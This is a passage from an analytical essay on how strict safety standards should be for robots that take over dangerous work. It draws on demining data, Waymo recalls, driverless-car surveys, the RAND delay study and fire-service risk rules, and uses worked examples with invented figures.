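At £2 million per death, an extra yearly risk of 1 in 1,250 is worth £1,600. Paying that to all 5,000 neighbours would cost £8 million a year. Removing the firefighters' risk is worth £40 million on the same scale, enough to cover the payment, although a fire department wouldn't have that £40 million in cash.

Endörfer thinks advance payment fails to give victims what they are owed. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm to a piece of a passing airliner. Ten million people like him each faced a one-in-a-million lifetime risk, so about ten such injuries were expected. On the ex ante view, Jeb is owed something for the tiny risk but nothing more for the arm. Endörfer finds this callous, and thinks the ex post view better explains why Jeb should be compensated for the injury itself. Under advance payment, a neighbour whom the robot cripples would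 likewise get only the £1,600 paid to everyone else in the street.

The neighbours could spend the £1,600 on insurance, which would pay the injured much more, but this would protect only those who bought it. Making the operator pay for actual injuries is simpler, and it gives him a reason to prevent them. Neither scheme can compensate the dead, so neither should replace a limit on the risk.

### The military debate

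Soldiers can often make themselves safer by shooting sooner or bombing from higher up, but this can put civilians at greater risk, a problem military ethics has long dealt with. In *The New Western Way of War* (2005), the sociologist Martin Shaw uses the term *risk-transfer war* and argues that Western governments have lost support when their soldiers died, especially in Vietnam, and have since moved the danger to civilians and local allies. In Kosovo in 1999, NATO lost nobody in combat while its aircraft bombed mostly from high altitude. Human Rights Watch put the civilian deaths at about 500. Shaw uses the term "small massacres" for repeated accidents that each kill a few civilians. No one intends them, but a government that fights this way can predict that they will happen. The same is true of a fire department whose robots kill five bystanders in every 100,000 jobs.

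The philosopher Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin defended a version of this priority in a 2005 article on the ethics of fighting terror. They argued that a conscript is a citizen in uniform and that the state needs a compelling reason to risk his life. In their view, the state may put his safety above that of civilians who live near terrorists in territory it doesn't control. Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer answered in the *New York Review of Books* in 2009 that soldiers must accept some risk to spare civilians, because soldiers and their enemies are the ones who make war dangerous. They proposed that an army fight among foreign civilians with the same care it would take if they were its own citizens.

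This dispute largely disappears when the robot is used in its operator's own country. Kasher and Yadlin rank the state's own civilians above its soldiers, so if firefighters are like soldiers, both sides would protect the pedestrian before the firefighter. They would disagree when an organisation sends machines abroad to protect its own staff and leaves the risk with local people. Unlike firefighters, soldiers also face an enemy who is trying to kill them, and in return for that risk they are allowed to kill him.

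Bradley Strawser argues in *Moral Predators* (2010) that an army has a duty to use drones. Under his *principle of unnecessary risk*, someone who orders another person to achieve a good aim must not expose that person to lethal risk if a safer method would work as well. He compares the drone to a robot that defuses bombs. Few people would send a person to the bomb instead, even a willing one, so the worker's consent doesn't remove the duty.

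But Strawser adds that the safer means must not violate justice or make the world worse. His principle would therefore require using a robot that did the job as well as the crew and killed no more bystanders, other things being equal. The robot in the ledger lowers total deaths, so it doesn't obviously make the world worse. But the other theories differ on whether it is unjust to the bystanders, so Strawser's principle alone doesn't settle this case.

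### Clearing mines

Humanitarian mine clearance has involved this choice since the 1990s. A *flail* beats the ground with chains and a *tiller* grinds it up, while the operator sits behind armour or works the machine by remote control. Any mine the machine misses endangers the farmers and children who return to the land. They are persons served rather than bystanders, because the land is being cleared for them.

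International standards set a demanding rule to protect people who use the land after demining. *A Study of Mechanical Application in Demining* (2004), from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD), reports that land counts as cleared only once the demining organisation has ensured the removal or destruction of all mines and unexploded munitions in a specified area to a specified depth. The rule applies to every clearance method and is not relaxed for methods that save deminers' lives. According to GICHD's *IED Clearance Good Practice Guide*, a 2018 revision changed the definition because depth alone is not enough to specify when a space such as a building is clear of improvised bombs.

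GICHD admits that no method can guarantee that every mine is gone, so the standards also specify how hard an organisation must try. GICHD's *Land release* requires "all reasonable effort", which an organisation has made when the expected result would not justify more resources. This requirement is close to ALARP, and UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, has circulated a technical note on it, *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021). If the "resources" included the risk to deminers, an authority might stop earlier where the remaining search was especially dangerous, and some of the deminers' risk would pass to the people who use the land.

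Suppose an area of land contains 1,000 working mines, each missed mine has a 1 in 5 chance of killing someone, and the number of deminers killed is proportional to the number of working mines they face.

| Method | Mines missed | Land users killed | Deminers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deminers only | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Machine that misses 1% | 10 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Machine that misses 5% | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
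| Machine that misses 5%, then deminers | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 |

A standard based on total deaths allows a machine working alone to miss up to 1.5 per cent of the mines, but the limit falls to 0.5 per cent if land users must be no worse off than they would be after clearance by deminers. Having deminers follow the machine is safer for both groups than any other method in the table, so their interests conflict only if the machine works alone.

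GICHD found that most demining programmes used machines to prepare the ground for deminers or dogs and rarely relied on machines alone. The main exception was excavators that dig out the soil for sifting or crushing. The Lebanese army also let flails do full clearance in scattered minefields to reduce casualties, presumably among its own engineers.

The evidence on what machines miss is mixed. In Croatia in 2002, machines encountered anti-personnel mines on 63 sites covering 5.5 million square metres, and the people and dogs that followed found none intact. In Bosnia, one apparently working mine was found near the base of a large tree after flails had treated about 780,000 square metres. These records are encouraging, but they don't give a miss rate because nobody knew how many mines had been there. GICHD itself calls the industry's data poor. It also thinks machines are underused, so it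 has some interest in the favourable cases.

McLean, Sargisson and colleagues, in *Throwing Out Mines*, report that flails approach 100 per cent clearance in good conditions, but that some field operators have seen rates of only 50 to 60 per cent. They attribute much of the gap to old mines whose firing mechanisms no longer work. A flail can strike such a mine without setting it off, and inspectors then record it as missed, because checking whether it still works is slow and dangerous. If they are right, the low rates overstate the danger, although a farmer who finds an intact mine can't tell whether it still works.

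The type of mine can matter more than a machine's average clearance rate. GICHD reports that in Mozambique, steel-wheeled vehicles set off 89 to 96 per cent of two common types of blast mine, but only about 2 per cent of POM-Z fragmentation mines. In Afghanistan, a German tiller destroyed about 80 blast mines but left two of an Iranian type that needs at least a second of steady pressure. A machine that works well in one district may therefore leave nearly every mine in another, and a second pass might not help.

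HMA Global SOPs' *Mechanical Demining* (2018), a set of procedures for clearance teams, describes a case where the bargain turned out badly. An anti-tank mine blew up under a remote-controlled 32-ton machine without hurting anyone, since the machine had no one inside. But it had left all the smaller anti-personnel mines behind, so people still had to search the whole area. Machines with drivers also leave workers at some risk. The demining specialist Andy Smith describes a flail in Eritrea that ran over an anti-tank mine its chains had failed to set off, injuring the driver.

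Speed is the best argument for letting machines work alone. While a team checks one field, people elsewhere are living among mines. If checking behind the machine in the table took an extra year, and three people died that year on uncleared land, the combination would result in 3.15 deaths. The machine that misses 1 per cent would then do better working alone, with two deaths, but the one that misses 5 per cent would still need deminers behind it. This tradeoff is between two groups of civilians who both have a claim to protection, rather than between workers and the public.

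Machines can save much of this time without lowering the standard. In GICHD's data from 15 countries, less than 3 per cent of the land that teams cleared contained mines or other munitions. A machine that helps to identify the empty land spares deminers a great deal of searching and lets them reach the mined ground sooner.

Consent is also different here, because an authority can ask the people who will use the land. GICHD suggests considering how much risk a community is prepared to accept and what it wants the land for. Villagers who need to plant this season might sensibly choose a quicker clearance that leaves a few more mines. But they face the same economic pressure as the deminer who took the job because there was no other, and they can't consent for everyone who will live with the result. GICHD warns that land use changes over time. A family may later build a house on a field the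 village accepted as safe enough for grazing cattle.

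## Arguments for holding machines to a stricter standard than people

A villager might forgive a deminer who missed a mine because he was afraid to probe under a bush, but not a machine that missed the same mine. The mine is equally dangerous either way, so a standard based on deaths alone would treat both misses alike. There are four main arguments for holding the machine to a stricter standard, and they lead to very different limits on its risk.

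### A machine has no life to protect

When a helicopter's engine fails on a power-line patrol, the pilot may aim for a road with cars on it because it is the only flat ground within reach. Most people would excuse her if the danger to the drivers was small compared with the danger to herself. The operator of a failing drone has no such excuse, because he can steer it into the trees and lose only the drone.

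In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, the roboticist Ronald Arkin applies this idea to war. A soldier who can't tell whether a man in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. Arkin expects robots to treat civilians better than soldiers do, first because robots "do not need to protect themselves" when a target is uncertain. A robot can hold its fire, and a commander can sacrifice it. His other reasons include better sensors and the absence of anger and fear. But he lists telling combatants from civilians among the unsolved problems, and waiting helps little if the robot still can't tell whether the man is armed.

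Arkin predicts what robots may be able to do. Turning his prediction into a limit takes a further premise: if only the danger to the crew excused part of the risk they imposed on others, the machine may not impose that part. The limit is then

machine's limit = crew's risk to others − the part that only self-protection excused.

In the ledger, crews kill one bystander per 100,000 jobs. Suppose 0.4 of those deaths happen because firefighters bring walls down from the side that is safer for them rather than for people in the street. A robot doesn't need that protection, so its limit is 0.6 deaths per 100,000 jobs. That is stricter than matching the crews' rate, but much looser than requiring a tenth of it. The gap between the human rate and the robot's limit might be wider for bridge inspection, if inspectors miss cracks partly because they are uneasy about leaning close to the steel.

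In July 2016, Dallas police used a robot in place of an officer to kill a cornered gunman who had killed five officers and wounded several others. They strapped a bomb to a robot that was not designed to kill, sent it to him and set the bomb off, which Fortune (2016) called an apparent first for American law enforcement. The police chief said he saw no other option, and the New Statesman explains that approaching the man would have put more officers in danger. The case tests whether protecting workers justifies the harm a machine does to others, but it is not evidence about autonomy, because officers steer such robots with a joystick, as Brookings' *Lethal robot marks a shift in policing tactics* points out.

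A commentary from the Future of Life Institute (2016) cites a test under which police may use deadly force only if they reasonably believe it necessary to prevent death or serious injury to an officer or a member of the public. Its author thinks Dallas police met that test when they used a robot carrying a bomb to kill a gunman. Had officers approached the gunman themselves, the danger to them could have justified shooting him. Because only a robot approached him, the justification has to come from a threat to someone else, such as the officers surrounding him. The bomb was defensible if he still posed such a threat, but if he didn't, the police could have waited without putting anyone at risk. The danger of approaching him explains why the police chief sent a robot instead of officers, but not why the robot had to kill him.

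Unlike the gunman, a pedestrian outside a burning warehouse did not create the danger, so she has an even stronger claim not to be put at risk to save a machine.

Treating the machine as expendable can endanger people who depend on it. Suppose a robot is holding a fire back from an occupied block of flats, and a leaning wall is about to crush the robot. The operator can push the wall into the street, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone. He should do so, because if he loses the robot, there is a 1 in 100 chance that the fire kills a resident.

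A defender of the stricter limit can agree, because protecting the residents justifies the push, and would justify it equally for a water pump. Once the residents have left, or a second robot is ready, the only remaining reason is the price of the machine, which still counts under ALARP. At £2 million per death and a disproportion factor of 10, the owner would have to sacrifice a £200,000 robot to spare a passer-by a 1 in 100 chance of death, but not a 1 in 1,000 chance. The excuse is therefore much weaker when a machine takes over the job, but it doesn't disappear entirely if the machine is expensive.

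### The same fault in every machine

On 18 May 2026, seven driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo's filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes this to software that failed to recognise the roadworks or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. All of Waymo's 3,871 cars capable of driverless freeway travel had the defect. Seven human drivers could make the same mistake on one day, but probably for different reasons unless the cones misled them all.

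A fleet can have such a fault and still be safe on average. According to Waymo's own data, cited by The Robot Report, its vehicles have 91 per cent fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death than human drivers do.

Robots that share a program can fail together, so they can cause many deaths in one year even if their average is no higher than that of human crews. Suppose 1,000 human crews each have an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing one death in a year, while 1,000 robots share one program. In 99 years out of 100 the robots kill nobody, but in the other year a fault makes 100 of them kill one person each. Both groups cause an average of one death a year.

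| | Crews | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without deaths | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 100 |

An emergency service has a reason to prefer human crews even when expected deaths do not favour them, because it can cover for one failure more easily than for a hundred at once. Neighbouring brigades can lend robots to replace ones that break down in different weeks, but they have none to lend if every robot fails on the night of an earthquake.

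This argument can support a much stricter limit than the self-protection argument does. If a regulator borrowed HSE's limit of one in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people, the fault would have to be fifty times rarer, and the robots' average would fall to one death in 50 years. However, HSE wrote that limit for a single accident at one industrial site, whereas 100 deaths spread over a year leave time to intervene.

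When machines share a fault, one repair can also fix them all. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the May incidents, began updating the software on 16 June and had updated the whole fleet by 29 June. No fire brigade could retrain thousands of firefighters in two weeks. If the operator in the example grounded the robots after the first five deaths, it would prevent the other 95.

But the repair may not work. After Waymo's cars had illegally passed stopped school buses, the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November 2025, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, told the regulator of five more incidents that month, after Waymo said it had made updates to fix the problem. The freeway fault seems to have persisted too. Rivers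 (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that in November 2026 the company recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and others had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. California had barred the cars from its freeways days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). Grounding a fleet of fire robots would also leave every brigade without them at once, perhaps when it no longer has enough trained people to take over.

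Operators can reduce the danger without making any robot more reliable. If they install each new version on 50 of the 1,000 robots first, a fault that makes one robot in ten kill someone would cause about five deaths instead of 100. This works only for faults that appear in ordinary use. A small trial would not reveal a fault that lies dormant until an earthquake or a satellite navigation failure, so the case for a stricter limit is much stronger for such faults.

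### When extra safety is cheap

Suppose engineers have improved the ledger's robot so that it kills one bystander per 100,000 jobs, the same as the crew. A sensor that stops the blade when someone comes near would cut this to 0.2 deaths and cost £10 per job, or £1 million over 100,000 jobs. The department would pay £1.25 million for each death prevented, well under the round value of £2 million. It would be hard to justify leaving the sensor out just because firefighters are no safer. ALARP would require it even with a disproportion factor of 1.

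The same reasoning applies to people. If a cheap training course prevented as many deaths, the department should pay for that too. But a developer can copy a better program to every robot at almost no cost, while the department has to train each new recruit. Applying one rule to both may therefore set a stricter standard for robots.

However, the sensor may have drawbacks that matter more than its price. If it also stops the blade for smoke and flapping cloth, and the delays kill one trapped resident per 100,000 jobs, it causes more deaths than the 0.8 it prevents. Developers may not know how often this happens until the robots have worked at real fires. Some further improvement is also nearly always possible, so a regulator who requires every cheap one before approval might never approve anything.

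An assessor can answer the first part of this objection by counting the lost time as a drawback. To answer the second, the assessor can treat parity as the minimum for deployment and require the sensor once trials show that it helps. Cheap improvements are therefore a strong reason to make operators keep improving their robots, but a weaker reason to keep a robot out of service until it has them all.

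### What the public asks of machines

Surveys about cars give the best-known figures for how much safer people want machines to be. In *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*, Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) randomly assigned 499 people in China to answer questions about either human driving or self-driving cars. Both groups rated how acceptable they found various risks, such as one death a year per 10,000 people. The researchers then compared the levels of risk that the same share of each group would accept. By this measure, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. Half the respondents wanted a risk about 100 times lower than that of current traffic.

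Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey in South Korea with a similar result. Half the respondents accepted a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 from human driving, but only about 1 in 450,000 from self-driving cars. The actual risk on Korean roads was about 1 in 12,000, so half of them rejected a risk they already lived with. The absolute figures are therefore a poor basis for a legal limit. The ratio between the two accepted risks may be more informative, since whatever makes people understate the risk they tolerate probably affects both figures.

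Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked 4,566 Americans in three studies how safe a driver would have to be before they would accept a ride. Some answered about a self-driving car and others about a human driver for a company such as Uber. In the first study, only 11 per cent would ride in a self-driving car that had 10 per cent fewer accidents than the average driver, and even fewer would ride with a human driver that safe. At higher levels of safety, fewer people accepted the self-driving car than an equally safe human driver.

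Overconfidence explains some of these demands. The typical respondent in the first study thought that 66 per cent of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as he or she did, and people who rated themselves highly also demanded a safer self-driving car. Because respondents may have misread the percentages, the later studies asked about rank among American drivers instead. In the third study, people on average wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79 per cent of drivers and a human driver to be safer than 68 per cent. Shariff and colleagues told half the participants that most people overrate their own driving. Those participants rated themselves lower and demanded less safety from human drivers, but not significantly less from self-driving cars.

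More recent studies of other robots mostly examine how safe people feel. In *Robots in the City* (2026), which had only 25 human respondents, several Korean respondents worried that robots they met in the street might malfunction or move unpredictably. *Integrating Perceptions* (2025) found that people felt safer when a robot's behaviour was predictable, while repeated exposure changed little. For *Safe and Transparent Robots for Human-in-the-Loop Meat Processing* (2025), industry experts rated from 1 to 7 how safe they felt near a robot and whether they felt they had to monitor it. Such ratings can help a designer, but a regulator can't convert them into deaths per 100,000 jobs.

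The car surveys give numbers, but a regulator needs a reason to adopt them. One possible reason is that the people at risk should have a say in how much risk they bear. HSE already uses public preferences to value preventing a death, so it can hardly dismiss them here.

Yet some of these preferences would put the people who hold them in more danger. Shariff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people preferred a vaccine with a 2 per cent chance of failure over one with a 1 per cent chance of failure and a 0.01 per cent chance of causing harm itself. People seem to resent harm from something that was supposed to protect them. A fire robot that kills a neighbour might provoke the same reaction. Shariff and colleagues point out that public attitudes are not public policy, and a regulator who gave in to this reaction could leave other neighbours at greater risk from fires.

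Distrust is a better reason to take the surveys seriously. In another of their studies, Liu, Wang and Vincent told 292 Chinese students that a taxi driver or a self-driving car was as safe as the average human driver. The students accepted less risk from the car, and lower trust rather than greater fear accounted for the difference. If people suspect that a machine is more dangerous than its developer claims, it is sensible for them to ask for a safety margin. But the size of the margin should then depend on how good the evidence is, so a robot with a long, well-documented record would need a smaller one.

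The surveys are more useful for predicting resistance, but they cover only self-driving cars. A passenger who distrusts a self-driving taxi can refuse to get in, but the neighbours of a burning warehouse can't opt out of having a robot fight the fire, so their resistance would probably take the form of lawsuits or pressure on the city council. The surveys don't show whether neighbours would be more forgiving than passengers, because they know the robot spares firefighters, or less forgiving, because they never chose to be near it.

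### The cost of waiting

If a city refuses to use the robot in the ledger until it is safer, crews keep doing the work. For every 100,000 jobs they do, 21 people die, compared with five if the robot did them. That is 16 more deaths in total, although four fewer bystanders die.

Suppose there are 100,000 jobs a year and the city waits five years for a robot that kills one bystander a year, instead of deploying one now that kills five. The wait leads to 80 more deaths overall. If the first robot would never have improved in service, the better one saves four more lives a year and offsets those deaths after another 20 years. If the first robot would have improved just as quickly in service, those deaths are never offset.

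*Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, uses 500 scenarios to compare introducing self-driving cars early with waiting until they are nearly perfect. In one scenario, cars that are 10 per cent safer than the average driver go on sale in 2020, become about 90 per cent safer by 2035, and account for 80 per cent of the miles driven after 40 years. They save 1.1 million American lives by 2070. In another, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which arrive in 2040 and reach 80 per cent of miles in 30 years. These save 580,000 lives by 2070. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in every scenario, and in most of them it also did so in the near term.

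These figures are not forecasts, because the model, as RAND explains, calculates the consequences of whatever the user assumes about how fast the cars spread and improve. The most important assumption is that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road. If developers could improve them as quickly in simulators and on test tracks, waiting would do less harm. Kalra also warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry, and thought the right threshold probably lay between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. Her husband had co-founded Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, though RAND says neither he nor his employers influenced the work.

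Waymo reports 91 per cent fewer serious crashes, which is close to what Kalra and Groves called nearly perfect, although Waymo's figure covers serious injuries as well as deaths. The company reached it with a few thousand of its own cars in selected cities, whereas the two scenarios involved selling barely better cars to everyone or keeping them off the road until 2040.

The assumption about learning is weaker for hazardous work. Fires are much rarer than car journeys, and a remotely controlled robot doesn't become a better driver by itself, although its operators may. A bridge drone can miss the same crack for years without anyone finding out, so its developer learns little from more inspections unless someone checks the results. But the ledger's robot doesn't need to learn to justify its use. It cuts total deaths by 76 per cent from its first day, whereas the cars in the early scenario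 start with an advantage of only 10 per cent.

Both calculations add everyone's deaths together. If only bystanders count, or if their lack of consent gives their deaths enough extra weight, the delay is beneficial. The case against delay is therefore strongest for machines that add little or no risk to the public.

A regulator can also approve the robot for some jobs and not others. Suppose police can clear the surrounding streets at half the sites, so that the robot kills nobody there. If brigades use robots at those sites and crews everywhere else, an average of 10 firefighters and 0.5 bystanders die per 100,000 jobs. That is half as many deaths as with crews alone, and neither group is worse off. Developers also get experience at real fires while they work on a robot safe enough for the other sites.

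## Firefighting and the people waiting to be saved

Clearing the streets protects the neighbours but not anyone still inside the building. A resident trapped upstairs depends on being rescued in time, so a slow robot can cause her death without touching anyone. Fire services already have a rule for weighing her life against the lives of the crew, but they wrote it when their only choice was whether to send people in.

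### The fire service's own rule

Firefighters usually learn the rule as a saying: risk a lot for a life, a little for property, and nothing for what is already lost. *Risk Management*, an article in the American trade magazine *Fire Engineering*, reports that most departments have adopted some version of it but often apply it badly.

The formal versions are more exact. MTAS's *Risk Management*, a sample procedure from a University of Tennessee service that advises local governments, permits activities that put firefighters at significant risk only where there is "a potential to save endangered lives". It treats routine work to protect property as inherently risky for firefighters. Firehouse's *Safety 101* addresses the last part of the saying, stating that no risk to firefighters is acceptable if there is no possibility of saving lives or property.

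The main US standard on firefighters' safety is the *Standard for Emergency Responder Health and Safety* (2024), or NFPA 1550, from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private non-profit. It merged three older standards, and its section on managing risk during emergencies comes from one of them, NFPA 1500. An NFPA standard binds a department only where it has been adopted, but Fire Engineering's *Defining Rescue and Risk-Managed Search for Fire Departments* warns that when a dead firefighter's family sues, the court will compare the department's policies with NFPA's recommendations anyway. OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, also included NFPA 1500 among the standards in an emergency-response rule it proposed in 2024 (*Consensus standards in proposed 1910.156*, 2024).

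Fire chiefs have made the limits on risk more explicit. The International Association of Fire Chiefs' *Rules of Engagement for Firefighter Survival* says that "no building is worth the life of a firefighter" and that crews should not search a space where nobody could have survived. It also explains that a commander can't just send people in for a quick look, because in tests some unprotected lightweight floors collapsed without warning 6.5 minutes after flames reached them, which could be when the first crew arrives.

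The City of Phoenix tells its firefighters to risk their lives a lot, "in a calculated manner, to save savable lives". A commander must judge, often from the street, whether a trapped person can still be alive. *Managing Risk* calls this a survivability profile and warns that all too often the person died long before that point. The London Fire Brigade accepts more risk as the potential benefit grows. It allows high-risk activities to save life or to stop an incident from escalating quickly, which could endanger people in the building next door.

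Firehouse's *Justifying Risk on the Fireground* (2024) asks how much "a lot" is in the saying "risk a lot to save a lot", which gives no figures. A commander who accepts a 1 in 50 chance of losing a firefighter to give a resident an even chance of survival is surely following the saying, and one who accepts a 1 in 5 chance might be too.

### How American firefighters die

In 2025, 83 American firefighters died on duty or within 24 hours of it, up from 69 in 2024, according to NVFC's *NFPA Releases Report on Fatal Firefighter Injuries in the U.S. for 2025*, a summary from the National Volunteer Fire Council. The lead author of the NFPA report says the number has nonetheless tended to fall since the series began nearly 50 years ago. Heart attacks killed 45 of the 83, including all 18 who died after going off duty. The other 65 died on duty:

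| Cause of death on duty, 2025 | Firefighters |
|---|---|
| Overexertion or strain | 29 |
| Vehicle crashes | 13 |
| Caught or trapped | 5 |
| Struck by an object | 5 |
| Falls | 4 |
| Assaults | 4 |
| Contact-related | 2 |
| Undetermined | 3 |

A robot that enters a building in place of a crew could most plausibly prevent deaths from being trapped, being struck, falling, or touching something dangerous. Those causes account for 16 deaths, some of which may have been unrelated to a burning building. Firehouse's *Cardiovascular Events Leading Cause of Firefighter Deaths in 2025* reports that a separate count by the US Fire Administration includes only two deaths from collapses. Robots might also prevent some heart attacks by doing the heavy hauling, but they won't prevent crashes on the way to the fire.

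The United States has roughly a million firefighters, so 83 deaths in a year is a risk of about 1 in 12,000, a sixth of the risk in the invented ledger for 100,000 jobs. That is an average over quiet stations and busy ones, and the risk to a crew under a failing roof is far higher. To justify a robot, a fire department therefore has to show that the particular jobs the robot will take over are the dangerous ones, rather than point to the national death toll.

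Fires kill far more residents than firefighters. Scientific American's *Firefighting Robots Go Autonomous* reports more than 3,000 deaths a year in American fires, about 80 of them firefighters. If robots prevented all 16 of the deaths described above but were slow enough to raise deaths among everyone else by 1 per cent, they would cause about 29 deaths. Many residents die before any crew could reach them, so a robot's speed matters only for those still alive when the engines arrive.

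### What the robots do, and what they leave to crews

The Los Angeles robot that cleared debris at the Fashion District fire is a Thermite RS3. Electronics360, an engineering news site, reports that it weighs 3,500 pounds (1.6 tonnes), has a top speed of 8 miles an hour and can run for 20 hours without refuelling. The LAFD says that it can deliver 2,500 gallons of water a minute and that its operator steers by video. The department bought it for jobs such as large commercial fires and timber buildings under construction, and said at the launch that it was "not the answer to all types of firefighting".

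Each minute of pumping at that rate delivers about 9.5 tonnes of water. Much of it drains away or boils off, but the rest adds weight to floors that the fire may already have weakened. This hardly matters in an empty warehouse, but a commander would have to consider it carefully if a resident or a search crew was inside. The hose also limits how far a robot can go. An older Wildfire Today overview describes most firefighting robots as tethered by the hose that supplies their water.

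New York's fire department has two four-legged Spot robots, made by Boston Dynamics, which it uses mainly to look around. One has cameras and a sensor, and the other has an arm, according to Fire Apparatus & Emergency Equipment's *Fire Departments Adopt Robotic Technologies for Their Operations*. The robots can operate autonomously, but Vision Systems Design's *FDNY to Place Two Boston Dynamics "Spot" Robots in Service* (2022) reports that firefighters were to control them remotely. By February 2026, nearly four years later, the department had sent them to only one emergency, according to ABC7 New York's *How FDNY is using robots in firefighting*.

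That emergency was the deadly collapse of a parking garage in Lower Manhattan in 2023. In a news report that Boston Dynamics reproduces, the department's chief of operations said that its robotics unit provided video from inside and then flew drones through the building to assess it. The mayor was glad that no person had to go into such an unstable structure. A crew's strength and speed matter little for this task, though one collapse can't show how well the robots find people. A legged robot with a camera can survey a ramp about as well as a firefighter can, and losing the robot if the ramp gives way doesn't matter much.

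*Ukraine's new 1.3-ton robot firefighter shoots water up to 50 meters* (Zoria, 2026) reports that Rovertech developed the Zmiy Firefighter 2.0 with Ukraine's State Emergency Service, which received the company's first firefighting robot in 2025. The new version is also designed to carry wounded people out of danger, though presumably someone has to load them onto it first. Rescuers in a country at war have an extra reason to want such a machine, because a second strike may hit the site while they are working.

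Fire crews still do most rescue work, including searching smoke-filled rooms, forcing doors, and getting unconscious adults down the stairs. Fire Apparatus & Emergency Equipment describes one robot with a jawed arm that can open a door and drag about 50 pounds, the weight of a small child, along flat ground.

It is hard to know how often these robots break down or get in a crew's way, because most published accounts come from the departments that bought them, the companies that make them and the trade press. Fire Apparatus & Emergency Equipment's *Intelligent Robots* does describe some of the first robots out of the laboratory as poorly adapted to the field, and names cost, weight and storage space as continuing obstacles. A robot that doesn't fit in the local station has to come from further away. Setup can also take too long, as with the Wi-Fi link at the German chemical plant, and such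 a delay could be fatal to someone breathing smoke.

A robot could also do harm by opening a path for smoke. NFPA's draft text for its guide to structural firefighting advises that, until crews control the fire, victims are best protected by isolation from fire, smoke and hot air currents. A closed bedroom door may be keeping a resident alive. If an operator sends the robot through the wrong door to get water onto the fire, the smoke it lets through could kill her even if the robot is not near her.

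### Counting the person inside

As an example with invented figures, suppose a resident is trapped. A crew would give her a 60 per cent chance of survival, with 0.02 expected deaths among the firefighters. A robot is slower and would give her a 50 per cent chance, but would put no firefighter at risk.

| Expected deaths | Crew | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Firefighters | 0.02 | 0 |
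| Total | 0.42 | 0.50 |

The robot is the worse choice here, although it is perfectly safe in the sense that it injures nobody. It becomes the better choice once the expected deaths among the crew exceed 0.10, the difference it makes to the resident. In general, sending the crew leads to fewer deaths if

people trapped × (survival chance with crew − survival chance with robot) > expected crew deaths.

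With four people trapped, the crew would be the better choice until its own expected deaths reached 0.40. But commanders often don't know whether anyone is inside. If there is only a 1 in 10 chance that a living person is there, the crew's advantage shrinks to 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01 lives, less than the crew's 0.02 expected deaths, so the robot should go. The crew becomes the better choice only when the chance is above 1 in 5. This fits the fire chiefs' advice to be especially wary of abandoned buildings, where they think crews are unlikely to find anyone.

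When a department sends a robot instead of a crew, it takes away help the resident would otherwise have had, and her chance of dying rises from 40 to 50 per cent. This extra risk is easy to overlook because the fire kills her, not the robot. Failing to save someone is arguably different from endangering her, and a safety standard that covered only the harm machines do would be reasonable for a robot sent in addition to the usual crew, but not for one that replaces it. If nobody else could have gone in and she would have had only a 10 per cent chance of surviving alone, the same robot would raise that chance by 40 percentage points. A standard therefore has to compare the robot's failures to rescue with what would have happened without it. A fixed ceiling on failed rescues wouldn't work, because any ceiling low enough to be useful would also rule out the crew, which loses four residents in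 ten.

A standard that counts only bystanders leaves all this out. In the table below, the robot passes a standard if it causes no more deaths than the crew would among the people that standard counts. Neither the robot nor the crew puts any bystanders at risk.

| Whose deaths count | Crew risk 0.02 | Crew risk 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, added together | Fail (0.50 against 0.42) | Pass (0.50 against 0.55) |
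| Passers-by only | Pass (0 against 0) | Pass (0 against 0) |
| Passers-by and the resident | Fail (0.50 against 0.40) | Fail (0.50 against 0.40) |

If the standard counts only bystanders, the regulator approves the robot even where using it would cause more deaths overall. If the standard also counts trapped residents but not firefighters, the regulator rejects the robot however dangerous the building is for firefighters, even where using it would reduce total deaths. Only a standard that counts both residents and firefighters lets the regulator's decision change as the danger to firefighters grows.

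### Should a crew wait because there is a robot?

The fire service's rule assumes that the resident will probably die if firefighters don't go in. Fire Engineering's *Fireground Safety* argues that a commander at a rescue often cannot reduce, transfer or avoid the risk and can only accept it. A robot on the next truck gives the commander another option, so there is less reason to accept the risk.

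The better the robot, the less a crew adds to a resident's chance of survival. Take the resident with a 10 per cent chance if nobody comes. Sending the crew raises her chance to 60 per cent at an expected loss of 0.02 firefighters, which is 25 residents saved for each firefighter lost. If a robot could give her a 50 per cent chance, the crew would add only 10 percentage points, or five residents saved for each firefighter lost. If a better robot gave her a 59 per cent chance, the crew would add one point, and two firefighters would die for each additional resident saved. A life is at stake in all three cases, so a commander who follows the saying literally may risk a lot in all of them. With a robot available, the rule makes more sense if the risk has to be in proportion to what the crew can *add* to her chances.

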